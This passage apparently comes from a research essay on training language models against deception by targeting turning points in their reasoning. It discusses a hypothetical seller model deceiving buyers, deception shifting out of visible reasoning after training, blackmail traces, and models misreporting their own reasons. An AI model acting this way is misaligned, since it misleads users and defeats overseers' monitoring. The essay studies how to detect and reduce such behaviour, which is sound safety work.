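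Rollouts don't show what training would do, because they measure a sentence's effect only for the current weights. Once training changes those weights, the model may make the same choice somewhere else. Suppose that after training, the seller always writes "Next, I'll draft the reply" at the old turning point but still deceives the buyer in 25% of its replies, the same rate as before. The decision has moved from the reasoning into the reply. A search of the reasoning would find no turning point, and the harmful sentence would be gone, so training would appear to have succeeded.

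The deception rate measured for the preferred sentence may also change after training. In the previous section's worked example, the model went on to deceive 15% of the time after writing the preferred, honest sentence. That figure describes the model before training, when it wrote the sentence in only some of its responses. Once training makes the sentence common, the model may follow it less reliably.

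### Influence that builds up gradually

Some influences on a decision never appear as a turn in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues show this in the hint experiments from the previous section, where the share of answers matching a wrong hint usually rose gradually. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept only questions where the hint raised the share of matching answers by at least 10 percentage points.

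The model could no longer see the hint when it continued the copied reasoning, so the bias must have been in the reasoning itself, spread so thinly that the model did not immediately reject it.

Finding such small effects one sentence at a time would take a very large number of rollouts. If the share of hinted answers rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over 40 sentences of equal influence, each sentence raises it by 0.015. Near a share of 0.5, making that effect twice its standard error would take about 9,000 rollouts from just before the sentence and another 9,000 from just after it.

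The hint also affects what the model leaves out. The token "Wait", which often begins a check of earlier steps, appeared 30% less often with the hint present. A penalty can make a harmful sentence less likely, but it can't be applied to a check the model never wrote. Training would have to reward checks at places where the model could have made them.

Macar and colleagues used a different method to measure small effects on Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to interview a job candidate. They sampled 500 traces for each version of a résumé, ran one rollout from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. They averaged how much the sentences in each group changed the chance of an interview. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among the most common of those that strongly reduced this chance.

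Grouping sentences could help identify training targets when no single sentence is clearly pivotal, but averaging over a group can hide differences between contexts. For example, "The buyer probably won't ask about the brakes" could be part of a seller's plan to conceal a brake fault, or it could come just before a decision to disclose it. Training against the whole group would penalise both uses.

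### Plans that come back

Macar and colleagues removed plans from the blackmail traces and found that deleting a harmful plan from one position doesn't stop the model from writing it later.

Suppose a model deceives 80% of the time when its reasoning contains a certain plan and 10% of the time when the plan is completely absent. If the model returns to the plan in 60% of rollouts after its first appearance is deleted, the overall deception rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. The deletion therefore lowers the rate from 80% to 52%, rather than to 10%.

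Rollouts from a replacement sentence include the cases where a plan reappears, so they would give the realistic figure of 52%. Reappearing plans are therefore a bigger problem for choosing replacements by their wording than for choosing them by their measured deception rate.

### Checking a trained model

The most important check is to sample new responses from the original prompt and measure how often they end in deception. Rollouts from the old branch point would show only whether the model behaves better there, and the trained model may no longer reach that point. Sampling from the prompt captures deception however the model arrives at it, including gradually or through a deceptive plan that reappears later.

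This check takes much less compute than the search for turns. If training lowered the overall deception rate from 25% to 19%, about 740 responses from each version of the model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The search takes about 700 rollouts per turn, 50 from each of 14 sentences.

If the deception rate hasn't fallen enough, Jaipersaud and Creager's decomposition can help explain why. The harmful sentence may be almost as common as before, because near-certain tokens can be hard to change through training. If it has become rare, researchers can insert the old harmful sentence and its honest replacement into new traces and rerun the rollouts. If the model deceives more often after the honest sentence than it did after that sentence before training, this would show that it had learned to write the honest sentence without acting on it.

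The outcome judge should label actions separately from the reasoning, so that it doesn't label a deceptive action honest just because the reasoning leaves out the plan to deceive. Google's report revealed an alarming result by comparing the wording of the reasoning with signs of hacking in the solutions. Counting only hacking-related words would have suggested great improvement.

A model's description of what it would do is also an unreliable guide to what it does. Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of their conflicts in short fictional scenarios. When the model described its next action in a sentence, 47.8% of responses were harmful, compared with 73.8% when it had to make a tool call in the same scenarios. The tool version also listed five possible actions, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, someone who tested only the descriptions would have greatly underestimated how often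 the model acted harmfully when it had tools.

Asking the model to explain itself is even less informative. Hao and colleagues asked their models why they had left out the expected item. The models acknowledged the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was extreme, such as hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it was more plausible. So if a trained seller said it meant to be honest, that would be weak evidence that it did.

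The judge also needs a category for responses that are neither deceptive nor honest. In Jaipersaud and Creager's most realistic test, the model had to search a mailbox for the relevant facts, and only 2.8% of runs ended in harm. But 84% of runs ended in neither harm nor refusal, and about one in six of the rest were harmful. A seller that stopped answering questions about defects would likewise have a lower deception rate without becoming more honest.

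The trained model also needs testing in settings that supplied none of the training pairs, because a low rate of harmful choices in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. Adding a fictional scenario was enough to change Qwen's choices substantially. On the trend that Jaipersaud and Creager fitted, a conflict in which the model chose harm 99% of the time in a short prompt would produce a harmful choice only about 8% of the time once the scenario was added. The conflicts ranked similarly but not identically in the two contexts, with a correlation of 0.69.

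Researchers could do this with Merrill and Srivastava's five settings by training on turns from four, measuring deceptive actions in the fifth, and repeating the experiment with each setting held out once. They should also train a comparison model on the same number of sentence pairs from random positions in the same traces. If deception fell equally in both models, the improvement would have come from the extra training and not from targeting the turn.
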